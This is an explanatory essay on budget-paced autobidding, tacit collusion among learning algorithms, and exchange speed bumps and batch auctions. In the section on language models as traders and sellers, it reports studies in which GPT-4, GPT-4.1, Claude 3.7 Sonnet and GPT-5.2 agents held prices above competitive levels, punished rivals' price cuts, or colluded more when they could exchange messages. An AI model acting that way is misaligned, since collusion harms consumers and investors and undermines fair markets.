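A program that bids full value all day may run out of money by noon and miss cheaper impressions in the evening. Pacing avoids this by lowering every bid by a common factor. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) credits Santiago Balseiro and Yonatan Gur with starting research on how bidders with budgets can learn to do this in second-price auctions. Their 2019 rule, which Aggarwal and colleagues restate, seeks the most profit within a budget:

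1. Multiply the impression's value by 1/(1 + α) and bid the result. At the start, α is 0.
2. Compare the price paid with the plan, which is the budget divided by the number of auctions.
3. Add η × (price paid − plan) to α, where η is a small step size. If the result is negative, set α to 0.

The program repeats these steps until the auctions end or the money runs out. With $100 for 100 auctions, the plan is $1 per auction. The usual step size is about one over the square root of the number of auctions, here 0.1. The first three rounds might go as follows:

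| Round | Value | Factor | Bid | Best rival bid | Price paid | Over or under plan | New α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 | 1.00 | $4.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 | +$2.00 | 0.2 |
| 2 | $3.00 | 0.83 | $2.50 | $2.70 | $0 | −$1.00 | 0.1 |
| 3 | $4.40 | 0.91 | $4.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | +$1.00 | 0.2 |

In round 2, the program loses an impression worth $3.00 that would have cost $2.70. Without a budget, it would have bought the impression, but here it is saving money for better deals.

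Balseiro and Gur compared the rule's total profit with the most a bidder could have earned by knowing every value and price in advance. If values and prices come from one unchanging distribution, the gap grows no faster than the square root of the number of auctions, so the bound on the average gap per auction halves when the number of auctions quadruples. Real auctions are less regular because demand changes with the hour and the season.

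A program bidding for conversions under a cost target uses similar feedback but a different factor. It bids the chance of a conversion times the sum of the target and a margin, and adjusts the margin until the average cost meets the target. In the first table, the target is $30 and the margin is $20, so the program pays up to $50. A single factor is not the best rule in first-price auctions, because the program must also shade its bids.

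Rivals usually pace their bids too. Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* that when all bidders pace their bids at once, the auctions achieve at least half the highest possible "liquid welfare", the total that advertisers are willing and able to pay for what they receive. The guarantee holds even if the bids never stabilize.

### When loose and tight limits meet

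*Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2023) models autobidders that pace their bids in first-price auctions until prices settle. Suppose 1,000 identical impressions each have a 1 percent chance of a conversion. A loose advertiser will pay up to $40 per conversion but has a budget of $100. A tight advertiser will pay at most $20 but has plenty of money.

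The loose advertiser's program could bid $0.40 per impression, but pacing lowers its bid to $0.20, the most the tight advertiser will pay. Each wins 500 impressions and pays $20 per conversion. If the loose advertiser's budget doubles to $200, it wins all 1,000. Any budget beyond that only raises the price, up to $0.40. A looser target therefore drives out the tight bidder only if the loose bidder can also afford every impression.

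If neither advertiser has a cost limit, they split the impressions in proportion to their budgets. With budgets of $1 and $9, they get 10 and 90 percent. In this model, taking the last few percent of a market is very expensive. To raise its share from 90 to 99 percent, the second advertiser would have to spend $99 instead of $9. The first would still spend its dollar but get a tenth as many impressions.

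### Giving one's own program false instructions

An advertiser can sometimes gain by understating its budget. In an example adapted from Feng and colleagues, two advertisers buy ads on two websites. Each site can bring 1,000 clicks to the advertiser it suits and 500 to the other. A click is worth $1, and each advertiser has $500. If both report these values and budgets honestly, each spends $500 on the site that suits it and makes a profit of $500.

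If the first advertiser reports a budget of $250, the price of all the ads on its site falls to $250. It still gets its 1,000 clicks, and its profit rises to $750. The other advertiser has no reason to buy ads there, because 500 clicks for $250 is the same price per click as on its own site. But it is also tempted to understate its budget, and Feng and colleagues show that no pair of fixed reports is stable in this example. Advertisers who want only clicks and place no value on unspent money each do best by reporting honestly if the others do.

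Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) explain in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* why an advertiser can profit from giving its learning program a false value in second-price auctions. Suppose an impression is worth $0.40 to one advertiser and $0.50 to its only rival. If both give their programs their true values, the first advertiser almost always loses. If it claims a value of $1.00 instead, it wins nearly every auction and pays about $0.27 on average, for a profit of $0.13. It pays so little because the rival's program loses whether it bids $0.10 or $0.50, so that program never learns to bid the full $0.50.

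In first-price auctions, the opposite result holds for a large class of learning programs, provided their bidding settles into a stable pattern. The advertiser with the higher value then wins and pays about what the impression is worth to its rival. Kolumbus and Nisan found that advertisers also gain by exaggerating their values in auctions like those search engines use, though they expect the seller to lose less revenue when there are many bidders.

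Users don't always gain by giving their own programs false reports. In the quantity game, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* finds that firms that understate their costs to their programs end up in the same prisoner's dilemma as firms that pay sales bonuses. In some other games, both users gain. In a class of games with opposed interests, the two false reports cancel out, and both users earn what they would have earned by reporting truthfully.

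### The 2024 autobidding competition

In 2024, more than 1,500 teams entered an autobidding competition at NeurIPS, an AI research conference. *AuctionNet* (Su, Huo and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulated market used in the competition, built from advertising data from the Chinese company Alibaba. Forty-eight bidding programs, each with a budget and a target cost per conversion, compete for about 500,000 impressions over 48 rounds. Each program is given an estimate of each impression's chance of a conversion, but not its rivals' strategies. The three highest bidders each win an ad slot and pay the next highest bid.

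Chiappa and Wang (2024), in *Auto-bidding in real-time auctions via Oracle Imitation Learning*, give the scoring formula:

score = conversions × min(1, (target cost / actual cost)²)

With a $10 target, 100 conversions at an average of $10 score 100, and the same number at $12 score only 69. But exceeding the target slightly can raise the score. If a program with 100 conversions at $10 buys ten more at $14 each, its average cost rises to $10.36 and its score to 102. A few extra conversions raise the score of a program already at its target if each costs less than 1.5 times the target. Entrants therefore had a reason to treat the cost target as a soft limit, unlike the budget, which they couldn't exceed.

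Simple methods did well. In the tests by Su and colleagues, a greedy rule that repeatedly picks the best value for money beat standard programs trained by imitation or reinforcement learning, though nobody had tuned those programs for bidding. *General Track Winner (MingGeZheJiu) Presentation* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a winning entry that bid in proportion to each impression's value and changed the proportion over time.

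A second track was for generative models. The City University of Hong Kong reports that a team from the university and the video company Kuaishou came first (CityUHK, 2024). Gao, Mao and colleagues explain in *AIGB Track Winner (KGAB) Presentation* (2024) that the organizers' model learned by copying past bids, which limited it to average strategies. They trained their own model to explore other bids as well and gave it examples from expert bidders.

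*NeurIPS Auto Bidding in Large Scale Auctions Rank3 Solution*, by d0ng1ee, compares the third-placed team's final program in that track with a simpler one. The final program spent 95 percent of the budget, up from 71 percent with the simpler one. The share of advertisers whose costs ran 20 percent over target fell from 40 to 31 percent.

Rankings were unstable even at the top. In *General Track Winner (Dsat2) Presentation*, Chiappa and Gangopadhyay report that their team ranked first in the official phase and sixth in the final one. The contest also provides little evidence about aims, because every entrant tried to maximize the same score.

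### Field tests in 2025 and 2026

Companies have since tested new autobidders on live traffic. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) reports that its autobidder produced 5.1 percent more sales by value than an earlier program in a 22-day test with 300,000 advertisers on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. *HOBA* (2026) reports that in a December 2025 test of 4,982 campaigns, the value of conversions rose by 8.1 percent and the share of budgets spent rose from 94.2 to 97.8 percent.

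Other gains were smaller. *Beyond Single-Episode Optimization* (2026) found that on the shopping site AliExpress, spending rose by 1.96 percent and sales by 3.42 percent. That works out to about 1.4 percent more sales per dollar, although the paper gives 5.65 percent. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (2026) reports that the cost per click fell by 0.25 percent while revenue stayed flat.

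AliExpress assigned campaigns to the two programs at random, so part of its larger gains may have come from campaigns using the new program taking impressions from the rest. That part would disappear once every advertiser had the new program. Kuaishou avoided this problem by running the two programs in separate environments, each with a third of its traffic. According to *PlatformBid* (2026), the new program increased spending by 0.30 percent and conversions by 0.68 percent. The companies also started from different programs, so the separation may not explain why Kuaishou's gains were smaller.

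### Why bidders with limits persist

When an autobidder wins auctions, the sales revenue goes to the advertiser, who decides how much to give the program next month. Models in which a cautious firm shrinks because its rivals reinvest more therefore don't apply directly. A program that ignored its budget might win more impressions, but it would spend more than the advertiser had agreed to.

Feng and colleagues also point out that a budget protects an advertiser from unexpectedly high spending. In their model, outcomes can be far worse when advertisers can set only a maximum bid.

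The platform often supplies the bidding software, so it can replace the program without removing advertisers' limits. On Kuaishou, advertisers set budgets and cost or return targets. After testing a new program, Kuaishou moved all its live-streaming ads to it. The old program lost its whole share at once to one with the same kind of goal, limited by budgets and targets.

These bidders are now the norm. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) cites an estimate that autobidders manage more than 80 percent of online advertising traffic, though this figure covers traffic rather than spending. Performance Max, a Google campaign type with automated bidding, accounted for 62 percent of spending on Google Shopping ads in the last quarter of 2025, according to a report covered by Search Engine Land.

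One objection is that platforms earn more when targets are loose. In the first table, raising the target from $20 to $30 increases the platform's revenue from $600 to $1,500 and cuts the advertiser's profit from $450 to $250. Google said in 2025 that campaigns using its more flexible return targets got 19 percent more conversions on average. In the table, conversions rise by two-thirds while profit falls, so Google's figure doesn't show whether the advertisers made more money.

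In 2026, Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* warned that the results of campaigns beating their targets might move closer to those targets. It recommended that advertisers review budget-limited campaigns by 17 August. An advertiser who had entered a $30 target as a ceiling but was paying $20 per conversion could end up paying 50% more.

Advertisers can respond by tightening their targets. Kolumbus and Nisan expect other companies to offer better programs if a platform's own software serves the platform instead of the advertiser. Offering an alternative is harder in search and social media, where one company runs both the auction and the bidding tools. If targets loosen, ad bidders will bid more aggressively because the seller changed their instructions, even if no cautious bidder lost business to a bolder one.

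## Learning algorithms that settle on softer competition

In simulated auctions and securities markets, programs that learn by trial and error often compete less than theory predicts. Their bids stay low or their spreads stay wide, even though their owners want as much profit as possible and nobody tells the programs to cooperate.

### Learning by trial and error

Most of these experiments use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program comes to repeat the actions that have paid well. The program keeps a table with an estimate of what each possible action is worth. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random. After each round, it revises the estimate for the action it took:

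new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + γ × highest estimate in the table)

Here α is the weight on new experience and γ is the weight on future profit. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0, if an action has an estimate of $2.00 and earns $1.00, its estimate drops to $1.90. The program needs no knowledge of the market or its rivals. It usually experiments less over time. Some versions keep separate estimates for different situations, such as each possible price in the previous round.

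Two such programs can end up competing softly because each learns to punish the other's aggressive moves with its own, which makes undercutting unprofitable. Economists call this tacit collusion, since the threat of punishment replaces an agreement. Programs can also end up competing softly because they explore too little. Undercutting would then be profitable, but neither program has tried it often enough to learn this.

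### Low bids in first-price auctions

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, had two Q-learning programs bid repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each of them. The programs chose among 19 bids, from 0.05 to 0.95. Theory predicts that both will bid 0.95 in a single auction, whether it is first-price or second-price. After a million auctions, the programs bid 0.95 under second-price rules, but under first-price rules the seller's revenue averaged only 0.24 across 1,000 runs. Each bidder therefore made about 0.38 per first-price auction, compared with 0.025 if both had bid 0.95.

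These programs kept no record of past auctions apart from their estimates, so they could not learn a rule for punishing a rival's last bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute the low bids to what happens after one program tries bidding higher. Suppose both bid 0.30 until one discovers that 0.35 wins every time. The loser starts trying other bids, and the two may meet at 0.35. Each then wins half the auctions, as before, but pays more. Both still have a higher estimate for 0.30, so they tend to drift back down. Under second-price rules, the winner gains nothing by lowering its bid, so this downward pressure is absent.

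Giving the bidding programs more information removed most of the effect. When they received the highest rival bid after each auction, they could calculate what every possible bid would have earned and update the whole table at once. A program bidding 0.35 could calculate that 0.30 would lose to a rival at 0.35, which removed the incentive to return to the lower bid. Bids rose to about 0.90. Google began giving bidders this kind of feedback when it switched to first-price auctions.

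### Speculators who trade too little

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), two Q-learning speculators trade an asset whose value at the end of each period is available in advance to them but not to other investors. Buying more pushes up the price, so the speculators face the same problem as the two firms in the quantity example, and each would buy less in a cartel than under competition.

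When noise traders' random orders were small, the programs' profits were about 10 percent above the competitive level, or about three-quarters of the way from there to cartel profits. The programs could see the previous period's price, and they learned to punish aggressive trading. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single period, it gained in that period, but in the next one both programs traded aggressively and both lost. The extra profit disappeared when the programs could no longer see the previous price.

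When random orders were large, the price revealed little about what a rival had done, and the punishment stopped. A program forced to trade more gained at its rival's expense, and the rival did not react. Profits were still well above the competitive level because of a bias in how the programs learned. A large purchase can lose a lot if noise traders happen to buy at the same time. The program then underestimates the profit from large purchases and rarely tries them again, so it doesn't learn that the loss was bad luck. A lucky gain has less lasting effect, because the program repeats the trade and corrects its estimate.

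Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found the same bias in a similar market. Their Q-learning programs closed 86 percent of the gap, but when one program was forced to trade more, it gained the equivalent of 23 percent of one period's competitive profit, and its rival never responded. As in the auctions, updating the estimates for all actions at once removed the bias.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), columnist Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, which the Wharton paper's abstract rules out. His objection is strongest for markets with large random orders, where no threat of punishment deters either program from undercutting the other. Other investors lose more money whether or not the programs punish undercutting, but the remedies differ. Better feedback might free programs that are stuck in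 softer competition, but programs that punish rivals could use it to detect undercutting.

### Market makers who fail to undercut

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025), two Q-learning programs act as market makers, each quoting a price for one share to a million clients in turn. The share is worth either 0 or 4, with equal probability. Clients are more likely to buy when it is worth 4, so the competitive price is 2.68, above the share's average value of 2. Over 1,000 runs, the programs settled at an average price of 4.97. They had no memory of earlier prices, so neither could punish the other for undercutting.

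At a price of 5, each program earns an average of 0.30 per client. If one cut its price to 4.90, it would win every sale and earn an average of 0.59. But its profit from each client would be 0, 0.90 or 4.90, depending on whether the client buys and what the share is worth, with a standard deviation of 1.71. The programs choose each price at random only about 90 times per run. An average over 90 trials has a standard error of 0.18, more than half the 0.29 gain, so bad luck can easily hide the benefit of undercutting.

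Adding market makers brought prices closer to the competitive level, partly because a firm gains more by undercutting when more firms share each sale. Colliard and colleagues note that this matches Canadian stocks, where spreads narrowed as more high-frequency traders arrived. But trading algorithms mostly followed fixed rules until recently, so slow learning may not explain why those spreads narrowed.

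*Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets* (2022) finds that a large tick hinders competition between learning market makers, while a smaller one lowers trading costs but makes the programs slower to settle. In experiments by Colliard and colleagues, a very small tick could widen spreads, because the programs had more prices to test and tested each one less often.

### Language models as traders and sellers

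Language models can set prices without a long period of trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), sellers run by GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level. High prices alone don't show that a seller would punish a rival for undercutting, so Tran and Yu tested for punishment by copying a market while it was running, forcing one agent to act more aggressively in the copy, and comparing how its rival behaved in the two versions.

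No language model punished its rival in simulated trading unless instructed to. These traders earned competitive profits or less, so they had no cartel to protect. In a market for consumer goods, one of nine models, GPT-5.2, punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight runs. Many models wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated.

Training can teach an algorithm to punish price cuts as a side effect. Tran and Yu trained a small language model against a seller that kept undercutting it, and the model learned to match the cuts. When two copies of the trained model competed, they usually held prices near the monopoly level. In four of nine training runs, a seller that cut its price by 10 percent lost money because its rival followed. The deterrent was weak, since cuts of up to 5 percent were still profitable. When the same model was trained only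 against copies of itself, it priced close to the competitive level.

Communication can soften competition. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers run by GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet colluded more when they could message each other. Regulatory oversight reduced the collusion, though pressure to act urgently could sustain it. But messages aren't always enough. When Tran and Yu let traders controlled by a small model exchange messages, most proposed acting together, but none threatened a rival or responded when one defected.

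### When a more aggressive rival arrives

An aggressive newcomer can do very well against programs that have stopped learning. If two such programs each bid 0.30 in first-price auctions for items worth 1 and split the wins, a newcomer that bids 0.35 wins every auction and earns 0.65 each time, while the other two earn nothing.

Programs that keep learning can respond to a rival that undercuts them. Colliard and colleagues found that a market maker that experiments more earns more for a while, because it undercuts its rival more often when this is profitable. This ends the soft competition, but the rival then lowers its own price, so the first market maker loses its advantage and both end up worse off.

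Banchio and Skrzypacz found that a third learning bidder made low bids harder to sustain, although low bids returned when the programs put more weight on future profit. In another test, the two programs also faced an outside bid drawn at random between 0 and 1. The programs' bids rose mostly to 0.60 or 0.65, above 0.50, the best shared bid for the pair, but still far below the competitive 0.95.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to changing only the sellers' aims. The sellers, all copies of one language model, sold a consumer good. Some had instructions to value future profit ("patient"), and others to care only about the current round ("short-sighted"). The table gives averages over ten runs of each combination.

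| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted | About 0% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |
| Two patient, one using a smaller model | 21% |

A short-sighted rival cut the price increase by about half. A difference in model size had almost no effect, because the smaller model followed the larger one's price. Prices were even higher with three sellers than with two, and came close to the competitive level only with five.

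The short-sighted seller earned more than its patient rival, but less than it would have if both sellers had been patient. In one run, the patient seller charged about $1.65 and the short-sighted one about $1.60, with costs of $1 per unit. Under the study's demand formula, their profits would be 0.264 and 0.298 per round, respectively. Two patient sellers would each earn about 0.327. This matches the earlier example of price competition, in which an aggressive aim helped a firm beat its rival but lowered its own profit. However, this experiment varied how far ahead a seller looked, and no seller had a profit target at which it stopped.

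### Would this happen in real markets?

One objection is that Q-learning takes too long. Dou and colleagues' trading programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. If each period were one transaction, at the E-mini's rate of about ten transactions a second, that would take between 23 days and 158 years of nonstop trading. An advertiser that enters 10,000 auctions a day would need 100 days to reach the million auctions in the bidding experiment, and its rivals could change their programs in that time.

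Firms can shorten the learning period by first training programs in simulated markets, as some hedge funds do. Newer methods also learn faster. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* cites a 2026 study in which a modern form of reinforcement learning reached prices above the competitive level with much less training than Q-learning needs. In tests by Keppo and colleagues, pairs of patient language models settled after about 195 rounds.

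The simulated markets are also very simple. Banchio and Skrzypacz studied bidders that had equal, unchanging values, no budgets, and the same algorithm. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) points out that the low revenue in first-price auctions came from specific, symmetric Q-learning programs. Competing firms usually write their own code, and the mixed pairs in the table suggest that such differences can make competition less soft. But firms may become more alike if many rely on the same few AI models. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* warns that agents running the same model may make the same errors.

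There is little field evidence from either market. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a November 2026 survey of trading agents based on language models, reports that most evidence on their collective behaviour comes from simulations and that few studies cover such agents trading together in a live market. Human traders provide a precedent. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz showed that market makers avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the spread at 25 cents or more. Many people took this as a sign of tacit collusion.

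In advertising, the switch to first-price auctions gave bidders a chance to settle on very low bids, but prices on Xandr jumped after each switch. Unlike prices in the simulation, they did not later collapse to a quarter of the competitive level. Bidders on Xandr had many rivals and differed in how well they shaded their bids, so the simulated result may still hold for two identical programs that learn only whether they won.

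## Speed bumps and batch auctions

Exchanges choose to let the first message to arrive win, and some have tried other rules. They have delayed orders, updated stale quotes for their owners, collected orders into batches, and sold the right to go first. Each rule changes how much a head start is worth or who benefits from it. None depends on an algorithm's aim, so a rule can help a program with a bounded aim only indirectly, mainly by reducing the disadvantage of being slow.

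### Why a delay needs repricing

Every order sent to IEX passes through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays it by 350 microseconds. Delaying every order equally wouldn't by itself stop sniping.

Suppose a share price rises on an exchange 341 microseconds from IEX, the longest time Rosenbaum gives for news to travel between the exchanges in New Jersey. A sniper's order reaches IEX after 341 microseconds, and the market maker's cancellation arrives after 351. The table gives times in microseconds after the price change and leaves out the time computers need to react.

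| Rule | Stale offer disappears | Sniper's order takes effect | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 351 | 341 | Sniper |
| 350 microseconds for everyone | 701 | 691 | Sniper |
| The same, and the exchange reprices stale offers | 341 | 691 | Market maker |
| 4,000 microseconds for takers only | 351 | 4,341 | Market maker |

In the second row, both messages arrive 350 microseconds later than before, so the sniper keeps its 10-microsecond lead. Equally fast firms would have the same odds as before.

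IEX can beat the sniper because its own market data doesn't go through the coil. The slowest news reaches its software after 341 microseconds, and the software can then change quotes that are already in IEX's system. If the sniper's order takes as long as the news to cross New Jersey, IEX has 350 microseconds to work out a new price before the order comes out of the coil. Even if the order crossed New Jersey instantly, it would come out 9 microseconds after the slowest news arrived.

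A market maker with slow computers gets the same protection as one with fast computers, because IEX does the repricing. But IEX has to predict price changes from other exchanges' quotes, and it will miss some. In the earlier sniping example, the half-spread of 0.33 cents would fall to 0.18 cents if repricing caught half of the jumps, and to 0.04 cents if it caught nine in ten. Real spreads would fall by much less because they also cover other costs.

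### Delays for takers only

In 2019, Cboe proposed delaying orders that take liquidity on its EDGA stock exchange by four milliseconds. According to Markets Media's *Everything Slow is New Again* (2019), Cboe chose four milliseconds because it is the difference in transmission time between microwave and standard fibre links from the Chicago area to New Jersey. With the delay, a market maker using ordinary fibre could cancel a quote before a sniper with a microwave link reached it, but a market maker ten milliseconds slower than the sniper would still be too late.

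A delay for takers can also hurt investors who aren't sniping. Suppose an investor wants 3,000 shares, and three exchanges each show 1,000 for sale at $50.00. The investor sends an order for 1,000 to each. Two orders trade immediately, while the third waits out that exchange's delay. A fast provider on the third exchange sees the other two trades, guesses that more buying is coming, and withdraws its offer. The investor gets 2,000 shares and may have to pay more for the rest.

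If the delay is always four milliseconds, the investor can send the third order four milliseconds early. A random delay prevents this. The provider still has to be fast to see the trades elsewhere and react in time, so this rule rewards fast providers instead of fast takers.

A random delay has a different effect if it applies to everyone. If each message waits for a random time between 0 and W, a message with a head start of d takes effect first with probability

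1/2 + d/W − d²/(2W²)

Winners in London most often had a head start of 5 to 10 microseconds. With random delays of up to 2 milliseconds, a 10-microsecond head start wins only 50.5 percent of the time, so paying for it would make little sense. A head start of a full millisecond still wins 87.5 percent of the time. Traders could also partly make up for lower speed by sending several copies of a message. A single message waits one millisecond on average, but the shortest wait among nine copies averages only 0.2 milliseconds.

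Since 2019, Eurex, a German derivatives exchange, has delayed takers' orders in some share options by a few milliseconds at most, under a rule called Passive Liquidity Protection. Options market makers stand to gain more from such a delay than market makers in shares, because they have many more quotes to update. Eurex started with a trial and later extended the rule to more contracts, which suggests that its customers accepted the delay. But the extension doesn't show whether slower market makers gained market share or investors paid less.

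### Batch auctions

A frequent batch auction collects orders for a short interval and then clears them together at one price. If the interval is 100 milliseconds and news arrives after 20, every market maker has 80 milliseconds to cancel or change its quotes. A market maker that is 0.1 milliseconds slower than the snipers is at risk only if the news arrives in the last 0.1 milliseconds of an interval, which would be true of one news item in a thousand. Even then, several snipers would bid for the same shares in one auction. The highest bid wins, so competition pushes the price towards the new value and leaves the snipers little profit.

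Batching can itself create a cost when some traders have private information. *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* (Eibelshäuser and Smetak, 2022) illustrates this with a market maker selling two shares. One or two buyers will arrive, with equal probability. Each buyer is a sign that a share is worth $1 more, so the shares are worth $1 each if one buyer arrives and $2 each if two do. All buyers pay the price of the last share sold.

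The market maker would break even by asking $1 for the first share and $2 for the second. If it asks $1.50 for the first share instead, it makes $0.50 whenever only one buyer arrives. A rival that undercut it by offering a share at $1.40 would earn $0.40 with one buyer. With two buyers, the rival's share and the $1.50 share would both sell for $1.50, although each is worth $2, so the rival would lose $0.50. The rival would lose $0.05 on average, so nobody undercuts the market maker.

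Eibelshäuser and Smetak find that such markups can cost investors more than sniping does when trading is heavy and private information is common relative to public news. The markups disappear if traders can condition their orders on the imbalance between buyers and sellers in the auction.

Investors also have to wait for a batch to end, without knowing whether they will trade. Eibelshäuser and Smetak cite one estimate, from US data, that the best interval is about half a second, and another that markets should hold a couple of auctions a second.

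Kyle and Lee made a more radical proposal in 2017, under which traders would state a rate of buying or selling instead of an amount. A sniper buying at 1,000 shares a second would then get only one share from a head start of a millisecond. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) notes that the proposal would require a complete overhaul of trading systems, whereas exchanges can add a speed bump easily.

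### Selling the head start

Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, has sold faster access since April 2025. Its Timeboost rule delays ordinary transactions by 200 milliseconds but exempts those sent by the holder of an "express lane". Traders bid for each minute of control of the lane in a sealed second-price auction. The holder can react almost 200 milliseconds later than a rival and still have its transaction processed first.

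In the sniping example, the prize was worth 3.33 cents a minute. If the express lane guaranteed winning every race, several equally capable traders would each bid about 3.33 cents for it. Arbitrum would then collect the money that traders might otherwise have spent on speed. A slow liquidity provider would be no better off, because somebody would still trade against its stale quotes.

An auction for time also favors profit maximizers over programs that stop at a daily profit target. Once such a program reaches its target, it has no reason to bid for the lane, so a profit maximizer would win the remaining minutes. Repricing and batch auctions don't create this disadvantage.

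### Toronto's Alpha exchange

In 2015, the Canadian exchange Alpha added a random delay of one to three milliseconds to orders that would trade immediately, so liquidity providers could still cancel their quotes without waiting.

*The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that after the change, fast liquidity providers on Alpha made larger profits, at the expense of other providers and of the market as a whole. The harm was concentrated in stocks where providers had already been most exposed to immediate losses from price moves. A 2016 version of the study also reported that trading costs rose for takers across the market. Slow providers therefore don't seem to have gained. The delay moved profit to providers who could watch other exchanges and withdraw their quotes in time, as in the example of the investor who wanted 3,000 shares.

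An exchange with a small share of trading can raise costs on other exchanges by attracting the safest customers. Suppose providers face 100 orders, 10 of them from informed traders who each cost a provider 5 cents. To break even, providers have to earn 0.56 cents from each of the other 90. If a rival exchange attracts six of those 90 orders, the remaining providers have to earn 0.60 cents from each of the other 84, about 7 percent more.

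It's less clear that this happened on a large scale. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* reports that a 2018 study by Anderson and colleagues found no direct effect of Alpha's delay on the bid-ask spread. Alpha also changed its fees in the same redesign, so the fees could account for part of any change in trading costs. Some heavy users got more of their orders filled in return for slightly higher costs.

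Alpha's defenders argued that nobody had to use it. According to Wealth Professional's *TSX Alpha is under scrutiny from Australian academics*, the researchers' findings did not surprise brokers, and a manager at BMO Capital Markets said Alpha had been designed to work this way. Canada's industry regulator later published a more favourable review of speed bumps. An executive at TMX, which owns Alpha, welcomed the review as a correction of "suspect findings". According to Markets Media, Alpha averaged about 5.4 percent of Canadian trades, and Aequitas NEO, the other Canadian exchange with a delay, averaged 4.1 percent. The TMX executive thought delayed exchanges were close to their natural limit.

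### IEX's repricing order

IEX became a registered US stock exchange in 2016. At first, it repriced only orders that it did not display to other traders. In 2020, the SEC let it reprice displayed orders too, through an order type called D-Limit. When IEX's software predicts that the price is about to move against a D-Limit order, it changes the order to a less aggressive price.

Citadel Securities challenged the SEC's approval of D-Limit in court and lost in 2022. The case produced evidence of sniping. IEX's software detected an imminent price change for only 0.007 percent of the trading day, or about 1.6 seconds, yet 24 percent of trading on IEX took place in that time. If an investor's orders arrived at random moments, only about one in 14,000 would fall in those periods.

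Providers have used the protection heavily. IEX says traders have exchanged more than $3.5 trillion of shares through D-Limit orders, according to Markets Media. IEX's share of trading on US stock exchanges grew from 5.6 percent in the first half of 2025 to 8.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Including off-exchange trades, its share in that quarter was 4.3 percent. During regular hours, it handled 13.5 percent of exchange trading in S&P 500 stocks.

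This growth shows that an exchange can compete while protecting quotes from sniping. It doesn't show that slow providers gained on fast ones, because the figures don't separate the two and fast firms can also use D-Limit. The timing suggests that D-Limit isn't the whole explanation, because the order type dates from 2020, but IEX's share of exchange trading rose by more than 75 percent between 2024 and the first half of 2026. The figures also don't show whether snipers turned to quotes on other exchanges.

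### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

Taiwan's stock exchange made the opposite change, from batch auctions to continuous trading. Until March 2020, it collected orders in batches lasting 5 to 5.2 seconds, according to The Trade. It switched on the grounds that continuous trading would be more efficient and give traders more information before they traded, the Taipei Times (2020) reported.

Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, found that adverse selection, the cost to liquidity providers of trading with people who know more or react faster, rose substantially after the switch to continuous trading. Other trading costs fell, but this offset only part of the increase. Trading volume rose, and they think latency arbitrage was the likely reason. Another study of the switch, by Riccò and Wang (cited by Eibelshäuser and Smetak), found that spreads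 and volume had both been lower under batch auctions.

Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It reports that continuous trading brought narrower spreads, more liquidity, more stable prices and higher volume, all of which would help investors. Citadel Securities profits from continuous trading, but its objection to batches should be answered on its merits, since a five-second wait disadvantages someone who wants to trade now.

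The start of the pandemic makes all of these estimates less certain. In the two weeks before the switch, a sell-off had cut the value of Taiwanese shares by $340 billion. Citadel Securities compared Taiwan with Hong Kong to allow for this, but the comparison works only if the pandemic affected trading in both places similarly.

The studies agree that volume rose, but this isn't clear evidence of a benefit. In the London data, about 22 percent of trading volume took place in races. If continuous trading added races on that scale, total volume would rise by about 28 percent without any increase in trading by investors.

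Adverse selection, which hurts slow providers most, was higher after the switch, so batches had probably protected them. But the comparison doesn't measure how many of them left. It is also a poor test of frequent batch auctions, because Taiwan's batches lasted about ten times as long as the half-second estimated to be best for US shares.

In Europe, traders can choose between continuous trading and short batch auctions. Eibelshäuser and Smetak report that batch auctions held during the day accounted for only about 1.5 percent of European trading volume in January 2019. They also cite Ibikunle and Zhang, who found that more latency arbitrage in UK shares was associated with more trading in batch auctions. Ibikunle and Zhang interpret this as slower traders using the auctions as a "safe haven". If so, some slower traders responded to sniping by moving to the auctions, but records from the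 continuous market alone would make it look as if they had stopped trading.

### Why few exchanges change

The economist Ravi Jagannathan argues that researchers may be overlooking some practical reason why batch auctions aren't widely used, and calls for experiments to find it. In *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) offer an explanation based on how exchanges make money.

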